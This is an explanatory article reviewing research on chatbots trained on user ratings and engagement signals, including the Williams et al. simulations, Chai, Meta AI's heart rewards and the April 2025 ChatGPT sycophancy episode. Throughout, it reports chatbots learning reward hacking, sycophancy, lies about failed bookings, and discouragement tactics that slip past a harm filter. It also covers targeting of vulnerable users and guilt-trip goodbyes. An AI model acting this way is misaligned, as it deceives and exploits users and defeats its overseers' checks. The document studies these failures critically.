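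These tests contain nothing resembling a message from a dependent patient, so they don't trigger the harmful behavior. In computer security, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular cue is called a backdoor. An attacker usually creates it, but here it came from training on ordinary ratings.

Targeting only partly explains the normal test scores, because even models trained entirely on gameable users often got them. The tests cover a narrow range of behavior, and a model that supports a theft may not agree with a wrong quiz answer. In the comments on their post, one of the researchers guessed that adding the gameable users' character traits to the test questions would produce much worse scores, but they had not yet tried it. A company could also inspect answers to its own users, but outside evaluators usually can't because they don't have the conversations.

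### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing in safety data from two public collections in which people had compared safer and less safe answers. Even when it made up 75% of the training data, the therapy model remained about as harmful as before. But the model's scores on sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, so a company relying on those tests would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

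Next, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to filter out training conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. They tried giving it a short general instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. In one version, they used the rejected answers as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version solved the problem or clearly beat the others.

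The filter failed in two ways. In the therapy and politics settings, it caught most of the harmful answers, yet the model still learned to produce them. Among the answers that passed, slightly indulgent ones earned better ratings than frank ones, and the model extrapolated from that difference. By the end of training, the filter was rejecting almost every therapy conversation. A model can thus learn to give harmful answers from a training set in which a judge would call none of the answers harmful, if the ratings consistently favor the more indulgent of two acceptable answers.

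The booking setting favored the filter, whose input included the failed booking and whose instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to steer users away from booking. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll gives the example of a user who wanted tickets to an international film festival. The chatbot replied that reading subtitles for several films could be tiring and suggested starting with something shorter.

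The selection argument predicts this result. Lies and discouragement both let the chatbot avoid admitting the error. The filter usually caught the lies, so they no longer earned a thumbs-up, but the discouragement got through and still earned one. Discouragement had already appeared in training without a filter, so the filter favored an existing tactic over lying rather than creating a new one.

The discouragement was "harder to detect" mainly for a judge that had not been told to look for it. GPT-4o-mini let it through as a filter, when asked whether the chatbot's behavior was harmful. The researchers used the same model to measure the discouragement, but asked it specifically whether the chatbot was nudging the user not to book. A company that knew about the tactic could add that question to its filter. Carroll replies that this becomes a game of whack-a-mole. As long as avoiding the error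 earns the chatbot better ratings, blocking one tactic leaves room for another, possibly a subtler one. The experiment showed one such replacement, and Carroll is unsure where a longer series would lead. The experiment also did not test whether people would miss the discouragement, because all the users were simulated.

### What simulated users can establish

Language models played all the users, so the experiment did not test whether people notice influence. The rating models followed instructions. In the overspending scenario, for example, a gameable user's instructions said that they "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend." Someone who asks for approval, gets it and clicks thumbs-up has seen what happened. They may regret it later, which would make this a case of delayed harm, but the reward did not depend on hiding anything from them. The therapy result shows that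 training can teach a model to find people who reward harmful answers, but it provides little evidence about whether training favors influence because it goes unnoticed.

The politics setting has the same limitation, because its users were told to prefer answers that matched their ideology. The advice setting comes closer, because an undecided user may not notice which risks the chatbot left out. But the simulation guaranteed that the risky act felt good, which Williams and colleagues themselves call unrealistic.

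Only the booking setting is a clear case of hidden facts. Carroll says all of its users were gameable, because none of them could check the chatbot's claim at the time. Even here, the researchers had made it easy for the chatbot to discover lying as a strategy. They told it that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one, although they also forbade it to give ticket details without a successful search. They told the rating model that the user disliked errors. Every booking failed, and the conversation ended before any user could arrive at a hotel and find they had no room. In a real product, most bookings would succeed, and some angry customers would return.

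The researchers also rewarded the model over as many as ten steps of conversation, to see whether slower forms of influence would develop. Harm did not increase significantly compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make long-term manipulation more effective. They may be right, but the experiment provides no evidence that longer horizons give a system time to change what users want.

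Williams and colleagues respond to the criticism that their simulation is unrealistic by saying they aimed to show that such behavior can emerge, not how often it does. They argue that the simulated ratings need to be realistic only for a small minority of people, because the model learned to treat a small minority separately. Real people enjoy agreement, judge advice before its consequences arrive, and rate work they cannot check. Repeating the experiment on people with addictions would be expensive and hard to justify ethically. The argument about minorities is convincing for users whose profiles or messages clearly set them apart, but weaker when the cues are faint or the ratings noisy, as they often are with real users.

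The researchers expect that paid raters can also be gamed, but are harder to target individually because the model usually has no information about them.

### Larger models, later experiments and real users

The original paper reports repeating the training with three sizes of Gemma-2, an open model family from Google, and harmful behavior increased in all three. The largest had 27 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), more than Llama's 8 billion but still small for a commercial chatbot.

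The closest later experiment found a weaker effect. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, trained Llama-3.1-8B on simulated therapy conversations and varied the share of "biased" users, who rewarded the model for supporting harmful wishes. They then tested the model for deception on unrelated tasks. After KTO training with no biased users, it behaved deceptively in 27.9% of cases. The rate was 31.1% with 10% biased users, 30.2% with 20%, and only 32.2% when every user was biased. On a separate test of honesty under pressure, a 5% share of biased users lowered the score from 48.0 to 41.4. These results suggest that some dishonesty carries over to tasks where it was not rewarded. But Hu and colleagues did not check whether the model treated biased users differently from others, so they did not retest the 2% finding.

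In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) replaced the individual user with an audience. They trained two small models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts preferred by simulated readers. Harmful content increased in nine of ten combinations of model and type of harm, mostly from a low starting point. For example, invented or distorted facts in one model's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The one exception was the other model's posts, where they fell.

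El and Zou also showed some of the sales pitches to people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. Training on simulated approval can therefore produce text that real readers like better. Misrepresentation in that model's pitches rose only from 2.3% to 2.6%, so the result doesn't show that people preferred them for their false claims.

Newer models can also pick out vulnerable people without any training on user feedback. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models hidden instructions to sell customers an option they would not otherwise have recommended. In one scenario, a traveler mentioned being short of money, and the model used that as a reason to urge them to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Twelve models used customers' distress or money troubles to push the sale. The exceptions included GPT-6.1-sol,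 which promoted the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies.

The models in this study were prompted to sell, so it cannot show that ratings would teach the same behavior. It does show that many current models already have the skill Llama had to learn, and that a general-purpose filter may not detect it reliably. When Jiang and colleagues asked language models to distinguish exploitative sales talk from ordinary sales talk, the models' average accuracy was at most 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained for the task reached 79%.

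None of these studies trained a model on ratings from real users, but one examined such ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and looked for those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. This supports the assumption that some real users reward answers that may harm them, although the study usually could not observe whether harm followed.

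Sharma and colleagues also found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 interactions. Vulnerable users are not necessarily gameable, since a person in crisis may well prefer honest advice. But that rate is more than 3,000 per million conversations. If even a fraction of those users reward harmful answers and are easy to recognize, a model trained on feedback from a large product would have plenty of examples to learn from.

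## Chai: further messages and regenerations as reward

Chai is an app on which people chat with AI friends, mentors and fictional characters. Williams and colleagues had to simulate their users, but Chai already had millions of real ones. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai's developers turned these users' behavior into a reward, aiming for longer conversations and more users who came back. Their most successful reward used only whether people wrote again and whether they asked for a different reply.

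In a blog post about the method, Chai Research explains why it did not rely on paid raters. They cost money and find it harder to judge whether a reply is engaging than whether it is accurate or helpful. Users also supplied far more data. The app served over 70 million replies a day, which produced about 14 million regenerations, 6 million conversation endings and 2.1 million edits. Users gave only 700,000 star ratings, about one for every thirty of those actions.

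### Nine successes and a failure

Irvine and colleagues tried three ways of labeling a reply as engaging or not. Under the continuation label, a reply is engaging if the user sends at least K more messages after it. Under the regeneration label, it is engaging if the user does not ask for another version. The app also requested star ratings for 5% of replies, and under the third label a reply is engaging if it gets enough stars.

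If the chatbot replies ten times in a conversation, the simplest continuation rule, K = 1, counts the first nine replies as engaging, because the user wrote something after each of them, and the tenth as a failure. With K = 2, the first eight count as engaging and the last two do not. The labels are the same whether the user stopped because they were bored, fell asleep, or had used up the 70 messages a day that Chai allowed non-paying users.

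Suppose the user's tenth message says that they have to get up early. If the chatbot wishes them good night and they leave, the good night counts as a failure, as a considerate goodbye almost always does. If the chatbot answers that it will be lonely without them, and they write back to apologize, the chatbot's message counts as its tenth success and its eleventh counts as the failure instead.

Requiring two further messages (K = 2) removes part of this problem, because a guilt trip no longer counts as a success if the user apologizes once and leaves. Irvine and colleagues found that K = 2 also lengthened conversations more than K = 1, and that higher values brought no further gain. Adding the regeneration label probably does little to discourage guilt trips, because a person who feels guilty is more likely to reply than to request a new version.

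### Choosing among four replies

Chai used the labels to train a small reward model, which scored each reply given the last part of the conversation. The chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, which Chai had fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue made it dull. Each time a user wrote, the chatbot produced four candidate replies and the app showed the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N sampling. This leaves the chatbot's parameters unchanged, so switching off the reward model restores the original chatbot.

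Even so, it can make a rare behavior much more common. Suppose the chatbot answers 5% of goodbyes with a plea to stay, and the reward model always scores a plea highest. The user then sees a plea whenever at least one of the four candidates contains one:

1 − 0.95⁴ = 0.19

With four candidates, pleas rise from 5% of goodbyes to 19%, and with 16 they would reach 56%. Best-of-N cannot multiply a behavior's share by more than N, so it is a milder form of selection than repeated training. Irvine and colleagues got conversations about 14% longer with 16 candidates than with four, but they kept to four because more candidates cost more and slow the replies.

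### Longer conversations and more returning users

The reward models were trained on 50 million partial conversations. Each ends with a chatbot reply, so a conversation with ten replies appears ten times. Chai compared chatbots with and without each reward model in an A/B test that measured average conversation length over about twelve hours. It then tested the most promising models for thirty days, with at least 10,000 new users in each group.

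In the abstract, the gain in conversation length is up to 70%, but the largest gain in the body of the paper is 54%, and part of that came from a better chatbot. The largest gain from a reward model alone is 51%. The paper reads like an unfinished draft, with some results still marked "X", so 51% is the safer figure.

Between 62,000 and 24 million examples, each tenfold increase in data added about 11 percentage points to the gain, with no sign of leveling off. Making the reward model ten times larger added only about 5 points. A company that wants longer conversations therefore gets more from recording the behavior of more users than from building a bigger reward model.

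In one thirty-day test, Irvine and colleagues compared the two behavioral labels and a combination of them. The figures are changes relative to a group with no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% increase means that 13% were. The label that lengthened conversations the most increased retention the least. This difference is probably real, given margins of error on retention of about 4.5 points either way. The difference makes sense because a regeneration is a kind of complaint, while a further message can express interest, politeness or annoyance. Some replies that the continuation label favors may keep people in a conversation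 without making them want to come back.

Star ratings worked less well. Users gave four stars, the maximum, in 84% of ratings, and a reward model trained to predict four stars had no clear effect on conversation length.

Irvine and colleagues did not report what the favored replies contained. Better plots, more flirting or more pleading could each have produced the same numbers. They also did not ask whether users noticed any difference or were better off. Their average covers only conversations of up to 100 messages, which leaves out the heaviest use. They excluded longer conversations because a few enormous ones would have made the average unstable, but those are where people who cannot stop are most likely to be found. Chai released its models and the labeled conversations, so outside researchers could at least check how the reward model scores different kinds of goodbye.

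Meta later used a similar label for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. For *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict whether a user would reply within ten minutes. They also tried heart reactions, but used only predicted replies and thumbs-up to help select training examples. Training on these examples changed the chatbot's parameters, which Chai's method did not do. The main reward came from trained annotators, because the team found users' behavior too noisy. In week-long A/B tests, seven of eight new versions increased engagement, and the best raised engagement depth, a measure of how much active users did, by 19.4%. Too much else changed between versions to attribute these gains to the reply predictions. *CharacterFlywheel* lists length, emoji and preachiness among its main response metrics, but not manipulation or wellbeing.

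### Romance and claims of sentience

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence about what keeps people talking to a chatbot. The researchers studied 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm, mostly after using OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used a language model to label the messages and estimated how long a conversation continued after each type, adjusting for how far into the conversation the message came.

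After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long as after other messages. When users expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations apparently continued for more than 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. (The paper's wording is "more than 50% as long," but the effect it reports is positive.)

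These are only correlations, from a small group of people who had come to harm. A person who is falling in love will write more whatever the chatbot answers, and a long conversation leaves more room for romance. But a reward model also learns from correlations. If romantic replies in the log tend to be followed by many more messages, it may score them highly even if they do not cause anyone to stay. The size of this effect depends on how well the earlier messages, which the reward model also receives as input, already account for the difference in conversation length.

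### What companion apps say at goodbye

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides experimental evidence about goodbyes. It first audited six companion apps by having GPT-4o play a user 200 times per app. Each time, GPT-4o chatted casually for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye from a prepared list. On the five commercial apps, 37.4% of the replies were classified as using guilt, curiosity or some other emotional pressure to keep the user there. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.

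Chai's rate was the lowest of the five, which counts against the simple idea that rewarding continued conversation makes a chatbot guilt-trip users often. But Chai may have changed its methods after 2023, and the audit did not cover how any of the apps' models were trained. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behavior comes from optimization, developers' instructions or something else. For example, a chatbot fine-tuned on novels might beg people to stay simply because characters in novels do.

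The researchers then tested whether such replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received one of six replies. In another, 1,137 people only read a short exchange and rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages, on average | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|
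| A neutral farewell | 0.23 | 46 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 3.60 | 43 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 70 |
| "You're just going to leave?" | 1.46 | 60 |
| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 1.59 | 74 |

All five manipulative replies drew more messages than the neutral one, so a continuation label would tend to favor them all. But when the researchers examined 250 conversations that went on after a manipulative reply, they found that in 75.4% of them the user said again that they were leaving. The simplest rule would count the plea "I exist solely for you" as a success even though the user answered, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol."

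The promise of "one more thing" drew 3.6 messages on average, so it would also pass the stricter rule. In every conversation the researchers examined from that group, the person had continued out of curiosity. In a follow-up experiment, the same line made people more curious than a neutral farewell did, but it did not make them expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation more.

This result complicates the selection argument. Readers of the exchanges rated all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral one, but the promise of one more thing did not make them more inclined to quit. In the formula g − d × c, that promise may succeed because the penalty c is close to zero, even if d, the chance of noticing, is not. Users in the middle of a chat may notice less than readers asked about manipulation, so the experiment does not settle how large d is in practice. The plea and the grab increased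 the intention to quit by 24 and 28 points. A label based on the next message would miss this effect, though a thirty-day retention test might detect it.

### Entertainment or compulsion

Many users may want an app that holds their attention. Chai Research says people come to Chai for engaging conversation, storytelling and role-play. PR Newswire's *Conversation with CHAI AI* (2026), a press release, calls the app "the most engaging social AI" and also says the company aims to protect users' long-term wellbeing. Someone who stays up late because of a cliffhanger in a thriller is often glad they did. In a role-play, a character who grabs the user's arm may be doing what the user wanted, although the simulated users in the audit had only been making small talk.

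A rise in returning users is consistent with the entertainment defense, but people also return to things they wish they used less. To tell which is happening, a company would have to ask users some days later, outside the chat, whether they were glad they had spent the time. Chai already had the randomized groups for such a survey. It could also offer a clearly explained setting that turns off replies chosen to prolong the conversation. If people left the setting alone, and those with longer conversations were happier with them afterward, the entertainment defense would be strong. If people turned such replies off, or later regretted the extra time, the reward would be favoring something they did not endorse.

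*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that comes close to this test. The trial assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of a chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. But sadness when conversations ended was higher with the relationship-seeking versions and grew faster. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health.

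Participants talked for a set time about assigned topics, so the trial did not measure how long they would have stayed by choice. People also tire of entertainment they are happy to have paid for. But entertainment alone does not easily explain why people became sadder to part from a relationship-seeking chatbot while finding it less engaging and feeling less understood by it.

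## Meta AI: training on heart reactions

Chai rewarded its chatbot for keeping people talking. Meta instead trained a model for Meta AI, its general-purpose assistant, to earn heart emojis from users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the training and a test in the live product. Hearts rose by up to 28%, and the chatbot learned to say goodbye. Unlike Chai's developers, Meta's researchers also examined what the favored replies contained.

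### Why Meta chose hearts

Meta AI users can press and hold a reply to add a heart, as they might with a friend's message. The heart is a product rating, though Han and colleagues call it implicit feedback. People also use hearts to say thanks or to end a chat politely, so they may not expect one to train a model. The researchers analyzed de-identified conversations under Meta's terms of service, and an internal review board judged the study minimal risk.

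The team wanted a signal that was plentiful enough, easy to interpret and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check the link, they looked at whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. After adjusting for first-day chatbot use, a rate of heart reactions ten percentage points higher went with 8% higher odds of still being active. The same increase in the thumbs-up rate went with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds.

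This correlation gives little reason to expect that training for more hearts would produce more satisfied users. Odds are the chance of staying divided by the chance of leaving, so if 20% of users normally stay, 8% higher odds mean that 21.3% do. That increase corresponds to a difference of ten percentage points in the share of replies that get a heart, but only about 0.1% of replies get one, and the largest gain in the live test was 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to stay, which a correlation cannot show, a gain of that size would raise the odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

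### One reply in a thousand

The researchers trained the reward model on a million replies, each with up to ten turns of conversation. Because hearts are rare, they raised the share of replies with hearts to 10%. They treated the other 900,000 replies, which had no heart, as negative examples. But a missing heart, like an uncopied answer, is not necessarily a complaint, and many users probably never give hearts.

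Han and colleagues do not report how many people gave the 100,000 hearts used in training, so a small group could have given a large share of them. Suppose 1% of users put hearts on 5% of the replies they receive, and everyone else does so on 0.05%. The overall rate would be about 0.1%, and about half of all hearts would come from that 1% of users. Because the same model serves everyone, their taste would shape the replies that other people get. The hearts in Meta's data were also concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, including emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing.

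Because hearts are rare, the penalty for annoying people, which is c in the formula g − d × c, is also close to zero. If only one reader in 1,000 would normally give a reply a heart, annoying readers can barely lower its reward. If a gushing style raises that rate to one in 500 but irritates the other 499, the reward still doubles. The heart reward did not include thumbs-down ratings, which could have recorded the irritation.

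### Three rewards on separate prompts

Han and colleagues trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. All three used a helpfulness reward weighted 0.7 and a safety reward weighted 0.3, both based on expert annotators' judgments. The heart reward was weighted 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies, and training moved it toward the one with the highest combined score, with a penalty for straying from the starting model.

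Each of the three rewards scored replies to a different set of prompts. The safety reward applied to adversarial requests, the helpfulness reward mainly to instructions and reasoning tasks, and the heart reward to prompts from real users. On the user prompts, the winning reply was whichever of the four seemed most likely to get a heart, even if another was more helpful. The other two rewards could restrain the model only through what it learned on their own prompts. For future work, Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is also high.

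Given one reply that received a heart and one that didn't, the heart reward model scored the first higher 85% of the time. Some of this accuracy may have come from detecting grateful users rather than good replies. Nie and colleagues built similar models for Meta's AI characters and found that the models gave too much weight to the mood of earlier messages.

Han and colleagues tested a related worry on a public dataset of paired answers. Training on single rated answers instead of pairs lowered accuracy by only 3%. But they kept one answer at random from each pair, so the conversation itself did not help predict the rating. With real heart reactions, the conversation is a strong predictor, so the test probably understates the problem.

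The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Some users gave hearts to factual answers because they believed them, so a confident mistake can also get a heart. The researchers therefore expected the heart reward to improve only tone and style.

They also propose using the model that predicts hearts, alongside checks on safety and accuracy, to block versions of the chatbot predicted to get fewer hearts. Across ten earlier versions, none of them trained for hearts, the model's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Blocking versions this way would select for hearts again, before any user had seen the new version.

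### More hearts, less help

In the live test, Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The table shows the heart-reaction rates from this test alongside the researchers' other measurements.

| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
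| Safety violations on adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise in hearts is almost certainly real, with a margin of error from about 19% to 37%. The 9.7% rise is less certain, because its margin runs from under 1% to almost 19%. Both calculations treat every prompt as independent, although one person may send many, so the true uncertainty is larger.

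Han and colleagues put the loss in helpfulness at 4% and 16%. Percentages of a reward score are hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. But the helpfulness model was trained on pairs of answers, so the difference between two scores indicates how likely an annotator is to prefer one answer to the other. If the scores kept their original scale, a typical annotator would modestly favor the version trained without hearts, choosing it over the version trained most heavily on them about 56% of the time and over the middle version about 52% of the time.

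Safety violations rose by about 1.4 percentage points in both heart-trained versions, probably because users seldom reward a refusal, so the reward model scored refusals low even when they were right. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with praise in chat logs. Han and colleagues tried filtering such examples out of the heart data, but this helped little, so they relied on the safety reward, which compensated only in part. Tripling the heart weight did not add violations, so the effect may level off, or some of it may be chance. The test used adversarial prompts, so it does not measure how often ordinary users received unsafe replies.

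### Farewells, cheerfulness and the rest

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often close a conversation with a heart. The model learned to write closing messages whether or not the conversation was over. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the highest heart weight said "bye" turn after turn and wished the user a fantastic day. In another example, a user greeted a heart-trained model and it replied that it had been nice chatting. Both heart-trained versions ended replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the version trained without hearts.

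The chatbot also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Its replies stayed about the same length. Among the ten most common uses, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship.

The farewells are the most obvious change, but they explain little of the 28% increase. If messages with "bye" still get hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to the total number of hearts. Han and colleagues believe the rest came mainly from the warmer tone, which is plausible, but they did not isolate its effect. They relied on a sentiment classifier and on reading examples, and they acknowledge that these methods cannot capture subtler changes. Identifying what changed is even harder because users, rather than researchers, determine what the training rewards.

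A user can notice that a reply is warm without noticing how the warmth affects them. In one of the paper's examples, someone says that their day is going badly. Both versions of the chatbot offer to listen. The original then asks what is on the person's mind, while the heart-trained version instead says that tough times are temporary and introduces a list of resources. The reward model scored the heart-trained version's reply higher. The person may find that reply comforting or may take it as a cue to stop talking about the problem, and could send a heart either way.

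This would be an unnoticed effect, but the researchers had no measure that could detect it. For the live test, they report heart reactions but not whether people felt better, believed more of what they read, or came back the next week. The lack of findings about hidden influence is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

The hack counts against the idea of refined manipulation, because saying "bye" to someone typing gibberish is clumsy and ending conversations is a poor way to hold attention. Chai's continuation label would favor the opposite behavior, so training on user reactions does not push every chatbot toward the same kind of influence. A chatbot that ends conversations early may even be good for people who use it too much.

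But researchers found the problem by comparing versions, which users could not do because each saw only one. In the most affected version, "bye" appeared in one reply in 36 instead of one in 139, a difference few people would have noticed. The rate of heart reactions did not reveal the problem either. It was highest for the version with the most obvious fault, so anyone choosing by hearts alone would have released that version.

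The clumsiness also fits the formula, because training does little to favor subtle influence over obvious influence when objections barely lower the reward. The test supports the simpler claim that training makes any behavior that earns the signal more common, including behavior its designers did not want. It is a poor test of whether training favors influence because users miss it, since the reward from hearts barely drops when users do notice.

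### What Meta has published since

Han and colleagues thought the version with a heart weight of 0.1 was a good balance. They proposed firmer limits on reward hacking, better ways to inspect changes in behavior, and signals closer to long-term satisfaction, such as trust or retention.

Nie and colleagues were more skeptical in their 2026 report. They concluded that predictions of users' reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, because the chatbot could too easily exploit biases in these predictions. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to clarifying questions, so the reward favored long answers over questions. Users also gave many thumbs-up at the end of conversations, where thanks and good wishes are common. Nie and colleagues connect this bias to the flattery that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. The two biases would also help explain why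 Han's model asked fewer questions and said more goodbyes.

One version failed in a live test, where engagement depth fell by 2.9%. A reward model based on user traffic had scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, but a reward model based on internal conversations had done so in only 43.7%. Because of this failure, Nie and colleagues now treat a very high score from a reward model as a warning. The failure was also one reason they used predicted reactions only to select training examples.

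Hiding a habit from the reward model may not stop it. When the same team hid all emojis from the reward model, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48, because the chatbot copied the style of earlier messages. Similarly, the chatbot might keep some of its farewells even if the reward model ignored the word "bye".

This does not show that Meta gave up on user signals after the heart experiment. Nie and colleagues' report covers versions released up to April 2025, before the July 2025 date on Han and colleagues' paper, and engagement remained its stated goal. In September 2025, Jin and colleagues went further and argued that continuing to train a deployed model on its users' conversations would bring major gains over training on a fixed set of chats.

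Meta has also widened its stated uses of the data. Meta (2025) announced that, from December 16, 2025, it would use conversations with its AI to help personalize the content and ads people see. This is separate from training a model, but Facebook's revised privacy policy covers training too. In *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, an analysis for a project that tracks changes to terms of service, Naidu (2025) reports that the policy covers feedback given to the AI and adds developing and improving Meta's AI as a purpose.

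In April 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* acknowledged that training on human approval partly encourages sycophancy, because reviewers sometimes reward what they believe to be true instead of what is true. In conversations chosen or written to provoke sycophancy, the new model behind Meta AI was sycophantic in 57.9% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and the full product, which has additional safeguards, was sycophantic in 50.1%. By July, the updated model's rate without those safeguards was 49.2%, according to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), compared with 32.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 65.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These rates do not separate the effect of users' reactions from that of paid reviewers or other training, or show how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary conversations.

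## ChatGPT in April 2025: thumbs-up data and flattery

OpenAI has explained in more detail than Meta how users' ratings can make a chatbot sycophantic, because it had a public failure to account for. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), posted on May 2, describes how the company trained and tested the update and why it decided to release it. According to the post, the model also validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

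### A new reward among older ones

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to the model's memory of earlier chats. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

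An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 points below a plain one, while the thumbs reward scores it 0.5 points above. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the primary reward has the rest, then

advantage of flattery = w × 0.5 − (1 − w) × 0.3

With w = 0.3, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.06 points. Suppose a better memory lets the model tailor its praise to each person, which raises the gain in thumbs from 0.5 to 0.8. Flattery then raises the total reward by 0.03. Without the thumbs reward, flattery would still lower the total by 0.3, however good the memory. An engineer who tests the thumbs reward and the better memory separately will find nothing wrong with either, and the flattery will appear only when both go into the same model.

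In this example, removing either change removes all the flattery, so no particular share of it can be attributed to the thumbs reward. The real case may be similar. To learn whether the thumbs reward was necessary, OpenAI would have to retrain the model without it, and the company has not reported that comparison in its post. OpenAI says that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

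OpenAI had first given a simpler explanation. In its April 29 statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback." The statement also describes thumbs data as a regular part of how OpenAI trains its models. In April, the company may therefore have added a separate reward for thumbs or given them more weight, rather than started using the data for the first time.

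### Who noticed what

Before the release, OpenAI ran the model through fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. A small number of users then tried the model in an A/B test and seemed to like it.

Some of the expert testers who chatted with the model at length said it felt slightly off. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an account published by DeepLearning.AI, says the testers had been told to focus on tone and style and had no explicit instructions about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable numbers than to its experts' vague unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

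The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward used. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not it is a better assistant. The test also measured side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, but flattery can improve those too.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance, but users soon complained in public that ChatGPT had become fawning. By Sunday the company agreed that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation, and this quickly softened the behavior. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about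 24 hours.

### One reply and many replies

Suppose a woman shows ChatGPT her plan for a café, and it calls the plan thoughtful and original. She can't tell from the reply whether the chatbot would say the same about any plan. Suppose also that half of all such plans are good, and that an honest chatbot praises 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. A plan it praises then has a 90% chance of being good. A flattering chatbot praises every plan, so a plan it praises still has only a 50% chance of being good, the same as before she asked. Both chatbots may give her the same reply, and her thumbs-up or thumbs-down records only what she thinks of that reply.

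Anyone can easily see the difference by submitting deliberately bad plans. The honest chatbot praises a bad plan one time in ten and the flatterer praises it every time, so the flatterer is a thousand times as likely to praise three in a row. People can also discover much the same thing without planning an experiment if they post the chatbot's replies publicly and compare them.

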